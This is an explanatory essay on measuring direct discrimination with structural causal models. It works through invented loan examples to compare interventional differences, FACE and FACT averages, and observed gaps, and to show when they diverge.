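# Direct discrimination as an interventional difference in positive-label probability between two groups

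## Direct discrimination and the basics of causal models

Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably because of a characteristic such as race, sex or religion. The words "because of" make this a causal claim, and a line of work in computer science and statistics uses causal models to state it precisely. If a bank refuses a loan to Mara, who belongs to a religious minority, the causal question is whether the bank would have refused her if she had belonged to the majority.

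Lawyers and philosophers call this the "but for" test. Sangiuliano, in *Discrimination*, describes it as a comparison with a nearby possible world, the same as ours except that the victim lacks the trait in question. The bank's records may show that it turns down the minority more often than the majority, but on their own they cannot show what it would have decided if Mara's religion had been different. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, treat this counterfactual question as the key to discrimination and base a numerical measure on it. The measure uses a few concepts that can be explained with a loan example.

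The protected attribute C is the characteristic on which decisions may not be based. It equals c- for members of the protected group (here the religious minority) and c+ for everyone else. The label L is the decision, which is either positive (l+, coded 1, the bank grants the loan) or negative (l-, coded 0). Z stands for the applicant's other attributes.

Indirect discrimination is using an apparently neutral criterion that puts the protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The standard example is redlining, which Zhang and Wu (2017) also use in *Anti-discrimination learning*. A lender decides by postcode, and because neighbourhoods differ in racial make-up, the postcode partly stands in for race even if the lender never asks applicants about it.

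The example needs some care, because much historical redlining was based on race. The Federal Housing Administration, the American agency that insured mortgages, began redlining in 1934, when its staff concluded that no loan could be sound in a neighbourhood that was, or might become, home to Black residents. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, the Federal Reserve defines redlining as "disparate treatment", the American legal term for direct discrimination, when the lender acts on the race of an area's residents. Lending by postcode is indirect discrimination only if the lender has some other reason for looking at postcodes.

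The "but for" question does not separate direct from indirect discrimination. Mara's bank might hold her religion against her, or it might avoid the postcodes where people of her religion tend to live. In both cases, it could be true that a member of the majority would have got the loan. To tell such cases apart, we need to describe the routes by which group membership can affect a decision.

### Three equations for a loan

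A structural causal model is such a description. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which fixes that variable from its direct causes and some background factors. The idea goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s; the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it its modern form in the 1990s. If income, high or low, is the only other attribute that matters, the loan needs three equations:

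- group: c = f_C(u_C)
- income: z = f_Z(c, u_Z)
- loan: l = f_L(c, z, u_L)

The variables in the model that appear on the right of an equation are the parents of the variable on the left. Group and income are the parents of the loan decision, and group is the only parent of income. The u terms are background factors, which are causes the modeller leaves unexplained. For income, u_Z might cover schooling, health and luck, while u_L covers whatever else influences the bank's decision. In a similar model of university admissions, *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the term corresponding to u_L for the impression an applicant leaves at interview. A person's context, written u, is the set of values that all the background factors take for that person.

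These equations describe causation in one direction only. Wright wrote the severity of a symptom as a multiple of the severity of the disease plus other factors. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that algebra lets us rearrange such an equation to put the disease alone on the left, as if the symptom caused it. Wright added arrows to rule out that reading. The arrows form the causal graph, with one arrow from each parent to each of its children. Here the arrows are C → Z, C → L and Z → L.

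A graph contains less information than the equations. It does not specify how income depends on group, or even whether it does, because an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero. Pearl stresses that the real assumptions are the missing arrows. The loan graph has no arrow from L to Z, so it assumes that the bank's decision has no effect on the income the applicant reported.

As an invented example, let u_Z and u_L be scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and let half of the applicants belong to each group. The equations for income and loan are then as follows.

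| Group | Income is high if u_Z is above | With high income, the bank lends if u_L is above | With low income, the bank lends if u_L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| c+ (majority) | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| c- (minority) | 60 | 30 | 80 |

Mara scores 50 on both. The equation for group puts her in the minority. A minority member needs 60 for a high income, so her income is low. The bank requires a score above 80 from minority applicants with low incomes, so it refuses her.

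Each of these steps is deterministic. Once u is fixed, the equation for group gives a value, that value and u_Z give an income, and group and income together with u_L give a decision. In any model whose variables can be computed in order like this, the context uniquely determines every variable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Probability enters only through a distribution over contexts, P(u), which describes how common each kind of person is in the population. This is why Zhang and colleagues can write "individual u" as though a person and a context were the same thing.

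Much of this claim is a matter of definition, because u_L includes any other influence on the decision, such as the loan officer's mood that morning or a coin tossed over a borderline file. The modeller therefore cannot expect to observe u. The bank's files contain groups, incomes and decisions, but not the background scores.

### Replacing one equation

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The intervention do(c+) replaces the equation for group with c = c+. Mara keeps her scores of 50 and 50. As a member of the majority she needs only 40 for a high income, so her income is now high. With a high income she needs only 20 from the bank, so she gets the loan. In this model, then, the bank would not have refused her if she had belonged to the majority.

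Changing her group also changed her income, because income is an effect of the group variable C. Her background scores stayed the same, as would any other variable in the model that is not an effect of C, including its causes.

A randomised drug trial makes a similar replacement in practice, because a coin toss decides who takes the drug instead of the education, insurance and habits that would otherwise have decided it. Researchers cannot assign people a religion at random, so with a protected attribute they usually make the replacement only in the model, and philosophers dispute whether setting a person's race or sex even makes sense. The procedure also rests on the substantive assumption that the equations are autonomous, meaning that changing one leaves the others unchanged. If every applicant belonged to the majority, the bank's managers might well rewrite their lending rule, but under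 do(c+) the rule stays the same.

The intervention do(c+) replaces the equation for group with the majority's value for every applicant, including Mara, and leaves each applicant's background unchanged. It is easy to confuse this with selecting the applicants who already have c+. Selecting them changes no equation and drops half of the applicants, which leaves only the backgrounds of the majority.

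Income illustrates the difference between selecting on a variable and intervening on it. In the invented population, 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority have high incomes. If we select only the high earners, 60% of them belong to the majority, because high income is evidence about an applicant's religion. If we instead raise everyone's income to the high level, the majority makes up 50% of high earners, the same as its share of all applicants, because raising income doesn't change anyone's religion. Zhang and Wu make the same point in symbols with a three-variable graph of the same shape, where selecting on the middle variable changes the distribution of its cause but intervening on it does not.

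Selecting people by the value of a variable gives evidence about that variable's causes, but setting the value by intervention does not, because an intervention removes the arrows into the variable. Whether do(c+) and selection lead to different loan rates therefore depends on what causes group membership C has, if any.

### Mediators and confounders

Income (Z) is a mediator in the loan graph because C influences it and it influences L. Group therefore affects the decision both directly, through C → L, and indirectly, through C → Z → L, and the two routes can matter to different people. Mara's refusal came entirely through income. If the bank had treated her as one of the majority but her income had stayed low, she would have needed a score above 70, and the bank would still have refused her.

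Idris, another minority applicant, has a background score of 80 for income and 25 for the loan. His income would be high in either group. The bank refuses him because it requires a loan score above 30 from minority applicants with high incomes, but he would get the loan as a majority member, since the threshold would then be 20. The "but for" question has the same answer for both applicants, but the bank's different treatment of the two groups decided the outcome only in Idris's case.

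Real loan graphs have more than one mediator. In Zhang and Wu's graph, race has arrows to postcode, income and the loan, and postcode and income each have an arrow to the loan. They regard the path through income as one a lender could justify and the path through postcode as indirect discrimination. This distinction is a judgement about lending and has to come from outside the graph.

A confounder is a common cause of C and L. Suppose the region where people grew up affects both their religion and which branch of the bank handles their application, and some branches are stricter than others. The graph then gains a variable for region, with one arrow into C and another into L. If the minority comes mostly from regions with strict branches, the bank will refuse minority applicants more often even if no branch considers religion and incomes are equal across the groups. Selecting the majority's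 files would then yield mostly files from lenient branches. But under do(c+), a minority applicant from a region with a strict branch stays in that region, and the same branch handles the file.

In a causal graph, a mediator and a confounder differ in the direction of one arrow, and researchers do not always agree on that direction. Zhang and Wu draw the arrow from race to postcode, which makes postcode a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim, in a template for such graphs, give postcode as an example of a confounder, a variable that the protected attribute does not influence. Zhang and Wu's arrow seems more plausible for an adult's present address in a segregated city, because lenders and restrictive covenants long kept people out of neighbourhoods by race. If the attribute is religion and the variable is where someone grew up, the arrow could easily run from place to religion.

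More data would not resolve such a disagreement, because mediators and confounders are both correlated with the attribute and the decision. This is why Pearl rejects every attempt to define confounding by correlations alone. Telling the two apart requires knowing, or assuming, which variables cause which.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the model is Markovian, which requires two things. First, the graph must have no cycles, so that no variable causes itself, even indirectly. If refused loans lower incomes and low incomes lead to refusals, a single income variable and a single loan variable would form a cycle. A modeller can avoid this by separating income before the decision from income after it. Second, the background factors must be independent of one another, so that knowing the ones that influence someone's religion gives no information about the ones that influence the bank's decision.

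Independence fails when a common cause is missing from the model. If the modeller leaves out the region of upbringing, it becomes part of both u_C and u_L, which are then correlated. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls such a model semi-Markovian. Adding region to the graph as a variable can restore independence, so a Markovian model can contain confounders as long as the graph includes them explicitly. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for COMPAS, a data set on the prediction of reoffending in Broward County, Florida, has double-headed arrows between race and both age and gender, the usual sign that these variables may share background factors with race.

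A Markovian model lets us calculate every causal effect from the graph and ordinary records, without knowing the functions or anyone's background scores. But it assumes that background factors are uncorrelated, and Pearl acknowledges that only an experiment or a further causal assumption can show whether this is true. A graph with missing arrows implies some patterns of independence that records might contradict, but the three-variable loan graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it would fit any records.

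Zhang and colleagues also assume that C has no parents in the model. Together with the independence of the background factors, this rules out any confounder of group and decision. That is easier to accept for sex than for religion, which people largely take from their family and the place where they grew up.

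## From two labels per individual to an average difference

A structural causal model gives every applicant two potential labels, the loan decision L_{c+}(u) under do(c+) and the loan decision L_{c-}(u) under do(c-). For Mara, who would get the loan only as a member of the majority, L_{c+}(u) = 1 and L_{c-}(u) = 0.

One of an applicant's two labels is always the decision the bank made. Mara belongs to the minority, so do(c-) changes nothing about her, and L_{c-}(u) is the refusal in the bank's files. Her other label, L_{c+}(u), is hypothetical. For a majority applicant, the files contain L_{c+}(u), and L_{c-}(u) is hypothetical. This is why, as *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) puts it, nobody ever fully observes an individual causal effect.

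The individual effect is the difference L_{c+}(u) - L_{c-}(u). It is 1 for people like Mara, who would get the loan only as members of the majority, -1 for people who would get it only as members of the minority, and 0 for people who would get it in both groups or in neither.

In a structural causal model, the difference L_{c+}(u) - L_{c-}(u) expresses an effect on a single individual. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) therefore seem too pessimistic when they write, in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, that these models cannot easily express such an effect. The practical obstacle is that the bank doesn't know anyone's u.

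### A bank with six kinds of applicant

In a smaller version of the loan model with the same graph, u_Z is 0, 1 or 2 and u_L is 0 or 1. This gives six equally likely contexts, few enough to list. Income is high for everyone with u_Z = 2, and for people with u_Z = 1 only if they belong to the majority. The bank lends only to applicants with high incomes, and it also requires u_L = 1 from minority applicants. One could think of u_L = 1 as making a good impression at the interview.

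A context also includes u_C, which determines a person's actual group. The table omits it because both interventions replace the only equation in which it appears. Each row can therefore include both majority and minority applicants.

| Context | u_Z | u_L | Income under do(c+) | L_{c+}(u) | Income under do(c-) | L_{c-}(u) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | low | 0 | low | 0 | 0 |
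| 2 | 0 | 1 | low | 0 | low | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | high | 1 | low | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | high | 1 | low | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | high | 1 | high | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | high | 1 | high | 1 | 0 |

The decision depends on group in contexts 3, 4 and 5. In contexts 3 and 4, the applicant has a high income only as a member of the majority. In context 5, the applicant has a high income in either group, but the extra requirement for minority applicants prevents the applicant from getting the loan as a member of the minority. The measure counts all three contexts the same way, whether group affects the decision through income or through the extra requirement.

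### Taking the average

Zhang and colleagues define their measure as the expectation of the individual difference over P(u), the distribution of contexts in the population. This expectation equals a difference between two loan rates, and the proof takes four steps.

1. The expectation weights each context's difference by the probability of that context and adds up the results: Σ_u P(u) [L_{c+}(u) - L_{c-}(u)].
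2. A sum of differences is a difference of sums, so this equals Σ_u P(u) L_{c+}(u) - Σ_u P(u) L_{c-}(u).
3. Because l+ = 1 and l- = 0, a context adds P(u) to the sum for c+ if the bank lends under do(c+), and nothing if it refuses. That sum is therefore the total probability of the contexts in which the bank lends under do(c+), which is the definition of P(l+|do(c+)).
4. By the same reasoning, the sum for c- is P(l+|do(c-)).

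The interventional difference is therefore P(l+|do(c+)) - P(l+|do(c-)). At the small bank, the positive rate is 4/6 if everyone belongs to the majority and 1/6 if everyone belongs to the minority, so the difference is 1/2. Averaging the last column of the table gives the same answer.

The second step is elementary, but the measure would be of little use without it. The expectation compares two labels of the same person, and no record contains both. Each of the two rates involves only one label per person, so a researcher may be able to estimate them separately. The proof holds for any graph, with or without confounders. Researchers need assumptions about the graph and confounders only to calculate the rates from records.

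Mara's bank has far more than six contexts, because its applicants' background scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the two scores are independent, the lending rate under each intervention is easy to calculate. Under do(c+), 60% of applicants have high incomes. The bank lends to 80% of them and to 30% of the other applicants, so its overall lending rate is 48% + 12% = 60%. Under do(c-), 40% of applicants have high incomes. The bank lends to 70% of them and to 20% of the others, so its overall rate is 28% + 12% = 40%. The interventional difference is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2.

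The third step works only because the label is coded 1 and 0. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply the same formula to the scores that language models give to résumés, using 60,800 constructed résumés for five occupations. The average difference is then a number of points rather than a difference between two rates. The outcome can also be a category with several values. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) note that with two possible outcomes, the effect on one equals the effect on the other with the opposite sign. This does not hold with three or more outcomes, so for a student's number of failures, which runs from 0 to 3, they also compare the expected number of failures.

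### Sign, range and threshold

The interventional difference lies between -1 and 1. It reaches 1 only if the bank would lend to everyone if the whole population belonged to the majority, and to no one if the whole population belonged to the minority. A positive value means belonging to the protected group lowers the rate of favourable decisions, and a negative value means it raises the rate.

The sign of the difference depends on which group comes first in the subtraction and which outcome counts as positive. Berarducci and colleagues analyse the Adult data set, an extract from American census records often used in fairness research, and calculate how the probability of a low income changes from male to female. They reverse both the groups and the outcome, so a positive number still indicates a disadvantage for women, whereas reversing only one would have changed the sign.

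The average difference equals the share of people who would get the loan only as members of the majority, minus the share who would get it only as members of the minority. At the small bank, nobody would get the loan only as a member of the minority, so the difference of 1/2 is the share of applicants whose loan depends on their group. In general the two shares can cancel, so the difference can be 0 even when some people's loans depend on their group.

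Zhang and colleagues choose a threshold τ and treat a model as free of discrimination if the absolute value of the difference is at most τ, so the difference doesn't have to be exactly 0. Taking the absolute value means that an advantage for the protected group counts as much as a disadvantage of the same size. *The Fairness Field Guide* likewise distinguishes between a strict version of each causal criterion, which allows no effect, and a relaxed version with a threshold.

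The derivation does not determine τ. In an example from the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues fit a causal model to the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and income as the label, and find a difference of 0.018. That is a net change of 18 labels per 1,000 people. They set τ at 0.01, which they call rigorous, so the model fails. It would have passed with τ = 0.05. Someone has to decide how many changed decisions are tolerable, and that number may be different for mortgages than for parole.

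### The name of the quantity

Zhang and colleagues call their measure the "discriminatory effect" (DE) in the first version of their paper, from 2017, and "true discrimination" in the final version, from 2018. They do not call it direct discrimination in either version.

One reason to keep the terms apart is that Xintao Wu, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote *The Fairness Field Guide*, which uses "direct discrimination" to mean the effect carried by the single arrow from group to decision. The guide calls the difference between the two interventional rates the "total causal effect" and the absence of that effect "total causal fairness". At the small bank, the total causal effect includes the loans that minority applicants lose because their incomes are lower.

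In the 2017 version, DE stands for "discriminatory effect", but elsewhere in this literature it usually means "direct effect". Makhlouf and colleagues use it in that second sense. Berarducci and colleagues write TE, for total effect, for the interventional difference, and reserve DE for the natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing a person's group while each mediator keeps the value it would have had in the original group. In one of their analyses of the Adult data, TE is 0.0053 and DE is -0.0051, so a reader who took DE to mean "discriminatory effect" would get the wrong sign.

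*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies causal measures to scores for the risk of reoffending. It uses DE in another sense, for a direct effect averaged only over people who actually belong to a given group. It is safest to rely on the formula rather than the abbreviation, and to check whether the mediators can change with the group and whose labels the average includes.

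Other names come from medicine and statistics, where researchers call the cause a treatment. The average treatment effect (ATE), or average causal effect, is the average difference between each individual's outcome with the treatment and without it. For discrimination, the treatment is group membership. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that the total effect and the ATE are the same quantity when the outcome has two values. The term "total effect" comes from a tradition that starts from equations and a graph, while "average treatment effect" comes from one that starts from each individual's two potential outcomes.

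The interventional difference is also called FACE, short for "fair on average causal effect". Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced FACE in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* as a condition that a decision procedure meets if its average causal effect is 0. They also use the name for the effect itself when they estimate it from data, so "a FACE of 0.1" would mean an interventional difference of 0.1 or −0.1, depending on which group's probability is subtracted from the other's.

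### Averaging over the protected group

The population average covers everyone, including members of the majority, so it depends partly on how the bank would have treated majority applicants if they had belonged to the minority. That is an odd basis for assessing a complaint of discrimination, because Mara wants to know whether she would have got the loan in the other group, and a complaint on behalf of all minority applicants would raise the same question about them.

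Khademi and colleagues cover this case with a second condition, "fair on average causal effect on the treated", or FACT. It averages the same individual differences, but only over the protected group. In this report's notation, the average is the expectation of L_{c+}(u) - L_{c-}(u) given c-. Statisticians call this average the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT or ATT). Here the "treated" are the members of the protected group, such as women or a religious minority, and no literal treatment is involved.

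The two averages can differ a good deal. Suppose the small bank has twelve applicants, two in each context. All the applicants in contexts 1 and 2 belong to the minority, all those in contexts 5 and 6 belong to the majority, and contexts 3 and 4 each have one applicant from each group. This could happen if the region where people grew up affected both their religion and their schooling. Group membership decides the loan for six of the twelve applicants, so the population average is still 1/2. It decides the loan for only two of the six minority applicants, so the minority average is 1/3. It does so for four of the six majority applicants, so their average is 2/3.

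The bank's rule is the same in all three calculations. The minority's average is lower because four of its six members have u_Z = 0 and would not get a loan in either group. A bank can therefore have a low FACT figure partly because members of the protected group were badly off before they applied.

Zhang and colleagues' assumptions exclude this situation. If C has no parents and the background factors are independent, a person's group gives no information about u_Z or u_L, so the six contexts are equally common in both groups and all three averages are 1/2. The choice between FACE and FACT matters only if group membership is associated with other causes of the decision, as when there is a confounder.

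Makhlouf and colleagues give an example with twelve women and twelve men, all invented job applicants, and list both potential labels for each. The company would hire 12 of the 24 if all were women and 9 if all were men, so the average difference in the population is 1/8 in favour of women. Among the actual women, the company hires 5 and would have hired 4 if they had been men, a difference of 1/12. Among the men, it hires 5 and would have hired 7 if they had been women, a difference of 1/6. The population average is always the average of the two group figures, weighted by group size. The observed gap between the groups is 0, because the company hires 5 out of 12 in each.

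Khademi and colleagues also compared FACE and FACT on 7,593 records from the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme in 2014, all of stops of men recorded as Black-Hispanic or White. They coded arrest as 1, so a positive effect is a disadvantage. For the whole population, they estimated that the odds of arrest were 1.31 times as high for Black-Hispanic men as for White men, a statistically significant result. For the Black-Hispanic men alone, they tried four ways of matching them with similar White men and found no significant effect. They conclude that the two measures can disagree about whether there is discrimination, and suggest that this may be because the measures cover different populations.

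The figures give only weak support for that explanation. The four estimates for Black-Hispanic men correspond to odds ratios between about 1.05 and 1.38, a range that includes the 1.31 for the whole population, and their margins of error are wide, so the effect in the protected group could easily be as large as in the population. The researchers also used weighting to estimate FACE and matching to estimate FACT, which could account for some of the gap. On the Adult data, both measures show an effect in the same direction. A woman's odds of earning more than $50,000 were 0.34 times a man's in the whole population and 0.56 times a man's in one of the matched comparisons for women.

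These results are odds ratios, which do not translate directly into interventional differences. At the small bank, the odds of a loan are 2 to 1 under do(c+) and 1 to 5 under do(c-), which gives an odds ratio of 10 and a difference of 1/2. An odds ratio of 1.31 would raise an arrest rate of 10% to about 13%, but a rate of 50% to about 57%.

Khademi and colleagues say in a footnote that their estimates probably represent direct rather than total effects. They adjusted for many recorded attributes, some of which race or gender may influence. If so, adjusting for them removes part of the effect that the interventional difference is meant to include. Their definition of FACE matches the interventional difference exactly, but their FACE estimates probably measure a narrower effect.

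## When the interventional difference and the observed gap come apart

A bank that wants to know its interventional difference has to work from its files alone. The simplest number it can calculate from them is the observed gap, which is the share of majority applicants who got a loan minus the share of minority applicants who did. The observed gap equals the interventional difference under certain assumptions, but without them either number can be zero while the other is large.

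### Measures that need only records

The observed gap is an observational measure, which means that anyone can calculate it from the joint distribution of the recorded variables. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, sorted 34 notions of fairness by the knowledge they require and placed 19 of them at the level of observation, which requires no causal model. Four are common:

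- The observed gap, P(l+|c+) - P(l+|c-), conditions on group alone. If it is 0, the decisions satisfy "demographic parity", also known as statistical parity.
- The ratio of positive rates, P(l+|c-) / P(l+|c+), also conditions on group alone, and equal rates give a ratio of 1.
- The gap within strata, P(l+|c+, e) - P(l+|c-, e), conditions on group and on attributes e, such as income, that someone has judged a legitimate reason for different decisions.
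- Equalized odds conditions on group and on the true outcome y, such as whether the applicant would repay. It requires P(l+|c+, y) = P(l+|c-, y), both for people who would repay and for people who would not.

The gap and the ratio can rank disparities differently. Approval rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.5 and a gap of 0.01. Rates of 90% and 70% give a ratio of 0.78, which is a smaller disparity, but a gap of 0.2, which is a larger one.

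The same decisions can look equal or very unequal depending on what one conditions on. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example in which a program screens seven men and five women for a job. It recommends four of the men and two of the women, so the gap in recommendation rates is 0.17 and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. Three combinations of education and experience occur among both sexes, and the gaps within them are 0, 0.5 and 1. Among applicants recorded as hired, the program recommends 60% of the men and 33% of the women. Among the rest, it recommends half of the men and half of the women.

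Each of these formulas compares people who are already in c+ with people who are already in c-, so none of them contains an intervention. Conditioning on more attributes narrows the comparison but does not change anyone's group.

### Why the numbers agree when group has no causes

Zhang and colleagues prove that the interventional difference equals the observed gap if the model is Markovian and C has no parent. In a Markovian model, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the loan graph, with income as the only other attribute, this gives P(c, z, l) = P(c) P(z|c) P(l|c, z).

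1. The intervention do(c+) replaces the equation for group. We therefore delete the factor P(c) and put c+ in place of c in the other factors, a rule known as truncated factorization. Summing over incomes gives P(l+|do(c+)) = Σ_z P(z|c+) P(l+|c+, z).
2. The rate among actual majority applicants is P(l+|c+) = P(l+, c+) / P(c+). The numerator is Σ_z P(c+) P(z|c+) P(l+|c+, z), with no factor deleted.
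3. P(c+) is the same for every income, so it comes out of the sum and cancels against the denominator. What remains is the expression in step 1.
4. The same steps give P(l+|do(c-)) = P(l+|c-), and subtracting one rate from the other gives the result.

At Mara's bank, group has no parent, so the lending rates in the files will be the same as under the two interventions, 60% for the majority and 40% for the minority. The observed gap of 0.2 therefore equals the interventional difference.

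The proof uses both assumptions. Independent background factors make the joint distribution a product, and the lack of parents makes the factor for C a constant. Suppose instead that the region r where people grew up influences their group, and that region and group determine the chance of a loan. The factor for C is then P(c+|r), which varies by region and cannot leave the sum. The two rates become:

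- under intervention, P(l+|do(c+)) = Σ_r P(r) P(l+|c+, r)
- under selection, P(l+|c+) = Σ_r P(r|c+) P(l+|c+, r)

Both formulas average the same approval rates, but the intervention weights each region by its share of all applicants, while selection weights it by its share of majority applicants.

Zhang and colleagues say they make the no-parent assumption to keep their results concise, and that it is easy to relax. The definition is easy to extend, but without the assumption the interventional difference may no longer equal the observed gap. The final version of their paper states the measure as P(l+|c+) - P(l+|c-), without a do-operator, so its causal interpretation depends on that equality. They remark that this is the "risk difference" researchers had long used, and that their derivation helps to show when it applies. Anyone who reports a risk difference as the causal effect of group membership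 is making the same assumptions or similar ones.

### Equal numbers, different quantities

An equality of this kind easily misleads, as a related dispute over counterfactual fairness shows. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this stricter condition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) and showed that under some assumptions it implies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that trivial changes make any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair, so the two conditions are basically equivalent.

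Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, rejects the second claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), using a counterexample with bell-shaped distributions. To illustrate the idea, suppose a bank ranks applicants by income within their own group and lends to the top half of each group. The observed gap is 0. If nothing causes group membership, the interventional difference is also 0. But whether an applicant would get the same decision in the other group depends on the rank they would have there. If everyone would have the same rank in both groups, no decision depends on group. If the two ranks are unrelated, half of all decisions depend on group, because a quarter of applicants would get the loan only in the majority and a quarter only in the minority.

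No experiment could distinguish these two worlds, because we never observe both ranks for the same person. Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, and advises readers to look for unstated assumptions behind any such equivalence.

The interventional difference is an average, so it is 0 in both worlds, and Silva's counterexample does not refute the equality proof. The advice still applies to that proof. The interventional difference describes what would happen to the same people in different groups, so it can change when the causal explanation changes, even if the files stay the same. The observed gap would not change, because it depends only on the files.

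### One set of files, two answers

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, 500 from each of two regions. The majority group makes up 80% of applicants in region A and 20% in region B. The bank approves 70% of applications from A and 30% from B, regardless of the applicant's group.

| Region | Group | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | c+ (majority) | 400 | 280 |
| A | c- (minority) | 100 | 70 |
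| B | c+ (majority) | 100 | 30 |
| B | c- (minority) | 400 | 120 |

The bank approves 310 of the 500 majority applicants and 190 of the 500 minority applicants. The observed gap is 0.62 - 0.38 = 0.24.

Perhaps region influences group, because people tend to adopt the religion of the place where they grew up. An intervention on group then leaves each applicant's region unchanged. Half of the applicants face an approval rate of 0.7 and half a rate of 0.3, so the overall rate is 0.5 under both do(c+) and do(c-), and the interventional difference is 0.

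Alternatively, group may influence region, because landlords in A turn the minority away. Group then has no parent, so the equality proof applies. Under do(c+), 80% of all applicants would live in A, and under do(c-) only 20% would. The interventional difference is 0.24.

Both models produce the same table. The first draws a region and then a group given the region, and the second draws a group and then a region given the group, but the joint distribution of region and group is the same, as is the approval rate in each region. Collecting more applications would not help distinguish the models. A test of independence would not help either, because both graphs imply that group and decision are independent within a region. Choosing between them would require information from outside these three columns, such as whether people moved before or after they joined their religion.

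The gap within strata is also only as reliable as the causal assumption behind the choice of what to hold fixed. Within each region the gap is 0, which is the correct interventional difference if region influences group. If group influences region, the gap misses the entire effect.

### A gap of zero with unequal treatment

The observed gap can also be zero when there is direct discrimination. Suppose a bank approves 80% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants in region A, and 40% and 20% in region B. A minority applicant's chances are 20 points lower in both regions. But 75% of minority applicants live in A, compared with 25% of majority applicants, so the bank approves 50% of each group overall.

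- The majority's approval rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.
- The minority's approval rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The observed gap is 0 and the ratio of positive rates is 1. If region influences group, intervening on group changes each person's chance of a positive label by 20 percentage points without changing where they live. The interventional difference is therefore 0.2, regardless of how many people live in each region. If group influenced region instead, the interventional difference would be 0, because minority members would live in the lenient region more often, which would offset their worse treatment.

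Researchers often rule out such exact cancellations with an assumption called faithfulness. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, report the usual defence that, for some common families of distributions, parameters picked at random would cancel exactly with probability zero. This defence does little to help here, because a near-cancellation that left a gap of 0.01 would mislead almost as badly, and banks do not pick their lending rules at random. A bank that had to equalize its approval rates could do so by lending more freely in region A while still treating minority applicants worse in both regions.

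### Causal and spurious parts of the gap

The two numbers are related by a simple decomposition:

observed gap = total effect + spurious effect

The total effect is the interventional difference. Plečko and Bareinboim build the spurious effect from the difference between selecting people by group and setting their group by intervention. In terms of C and L, it is [P(l+|c+) - P(l+|do(c+))] - [P(l+|c-) - P(l+|do(c-))]. Adding the total effect cancels the do terms and leaves the observed gap, so the decomposition is true by algebra, and its use lies in how we interpret the terms. The total effect compares the same people under the two group settings. Each bracket of the spurious effect holds the group setting fixed and compares the people who actually belong to that group with the whole population.

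| Lending rule | Direction of influence | Observed gap | Total effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups within a region | Region influences group | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Same for both groups within a region | Group influences region | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Stricter for the minority | Region influences group | 0 | 0.2 | -0.2 |
| Stricter for the minority | Group influences region | 0 | 0 | 0 |

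The size of the spurious part also depends on whose average effect we subtract from the observed gap. At the small bank with twelve applicants, most minority applicants were in too weak a position to get a loan whichever group they belonged to. The bank lends to all six majority applicants and none of the six minority applicants, so the observed gap is 1. Subtracting the total effect for the whole population, 1/2, leaves a spurious part of 1/2. Subtracting the average effect among minority applicants, 1/3, leaves 2/3. This 2/3 is how much better the actual majority would do than the actual minority if the bank and everyone else treated all of them as majority members.

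A "spurious" association, meaning one that does not come from an effect of C, can still be harmful. Fawkes and colleagues cite an example from Kusner and colleagues in which race is a protected attribute but the mother's race is not, so a lender could refuse people because of their mother's race. The resulting gap would count as spurious because the mother's race influences both the applicant's race and the decision. To block this, Kusner and colleagues require every cause of a protected attribute to be protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim read the American doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns neutral policies with unequal results, as covering spurious associations as well as indirect effects.

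How much of the observed gap is classed as causal and how much as spurious depends heavily on which variables the analyst treats as confounders. Berarducci and colleagues analysed the gap between men and women in the Adult income data twice. With education as the confounder and weekly hours as the mediator, the gap was about 0.19, and most of it was causal. With household relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the gap was 0.17 and 97% of it was spurious, nearly all because of household relationship. They speculate that the disparity is mainly an artefact of that variable.

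The second analysis seems mistaken. The relationship column has categories such as "husband" and "wife", so a person's sex partly determines the entry. If the arrow runs from sex to relationship, relationship is a mediator, and most of the 0.17 is part of the total effect. The first analysis has a milder form of the same problem, since education does not influence anyone's sex.

### What observational criteria cannot settle

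Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) prove a general limit on observational criteria in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, though for a different causal question. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if a causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even if we already know which variables are resolving.

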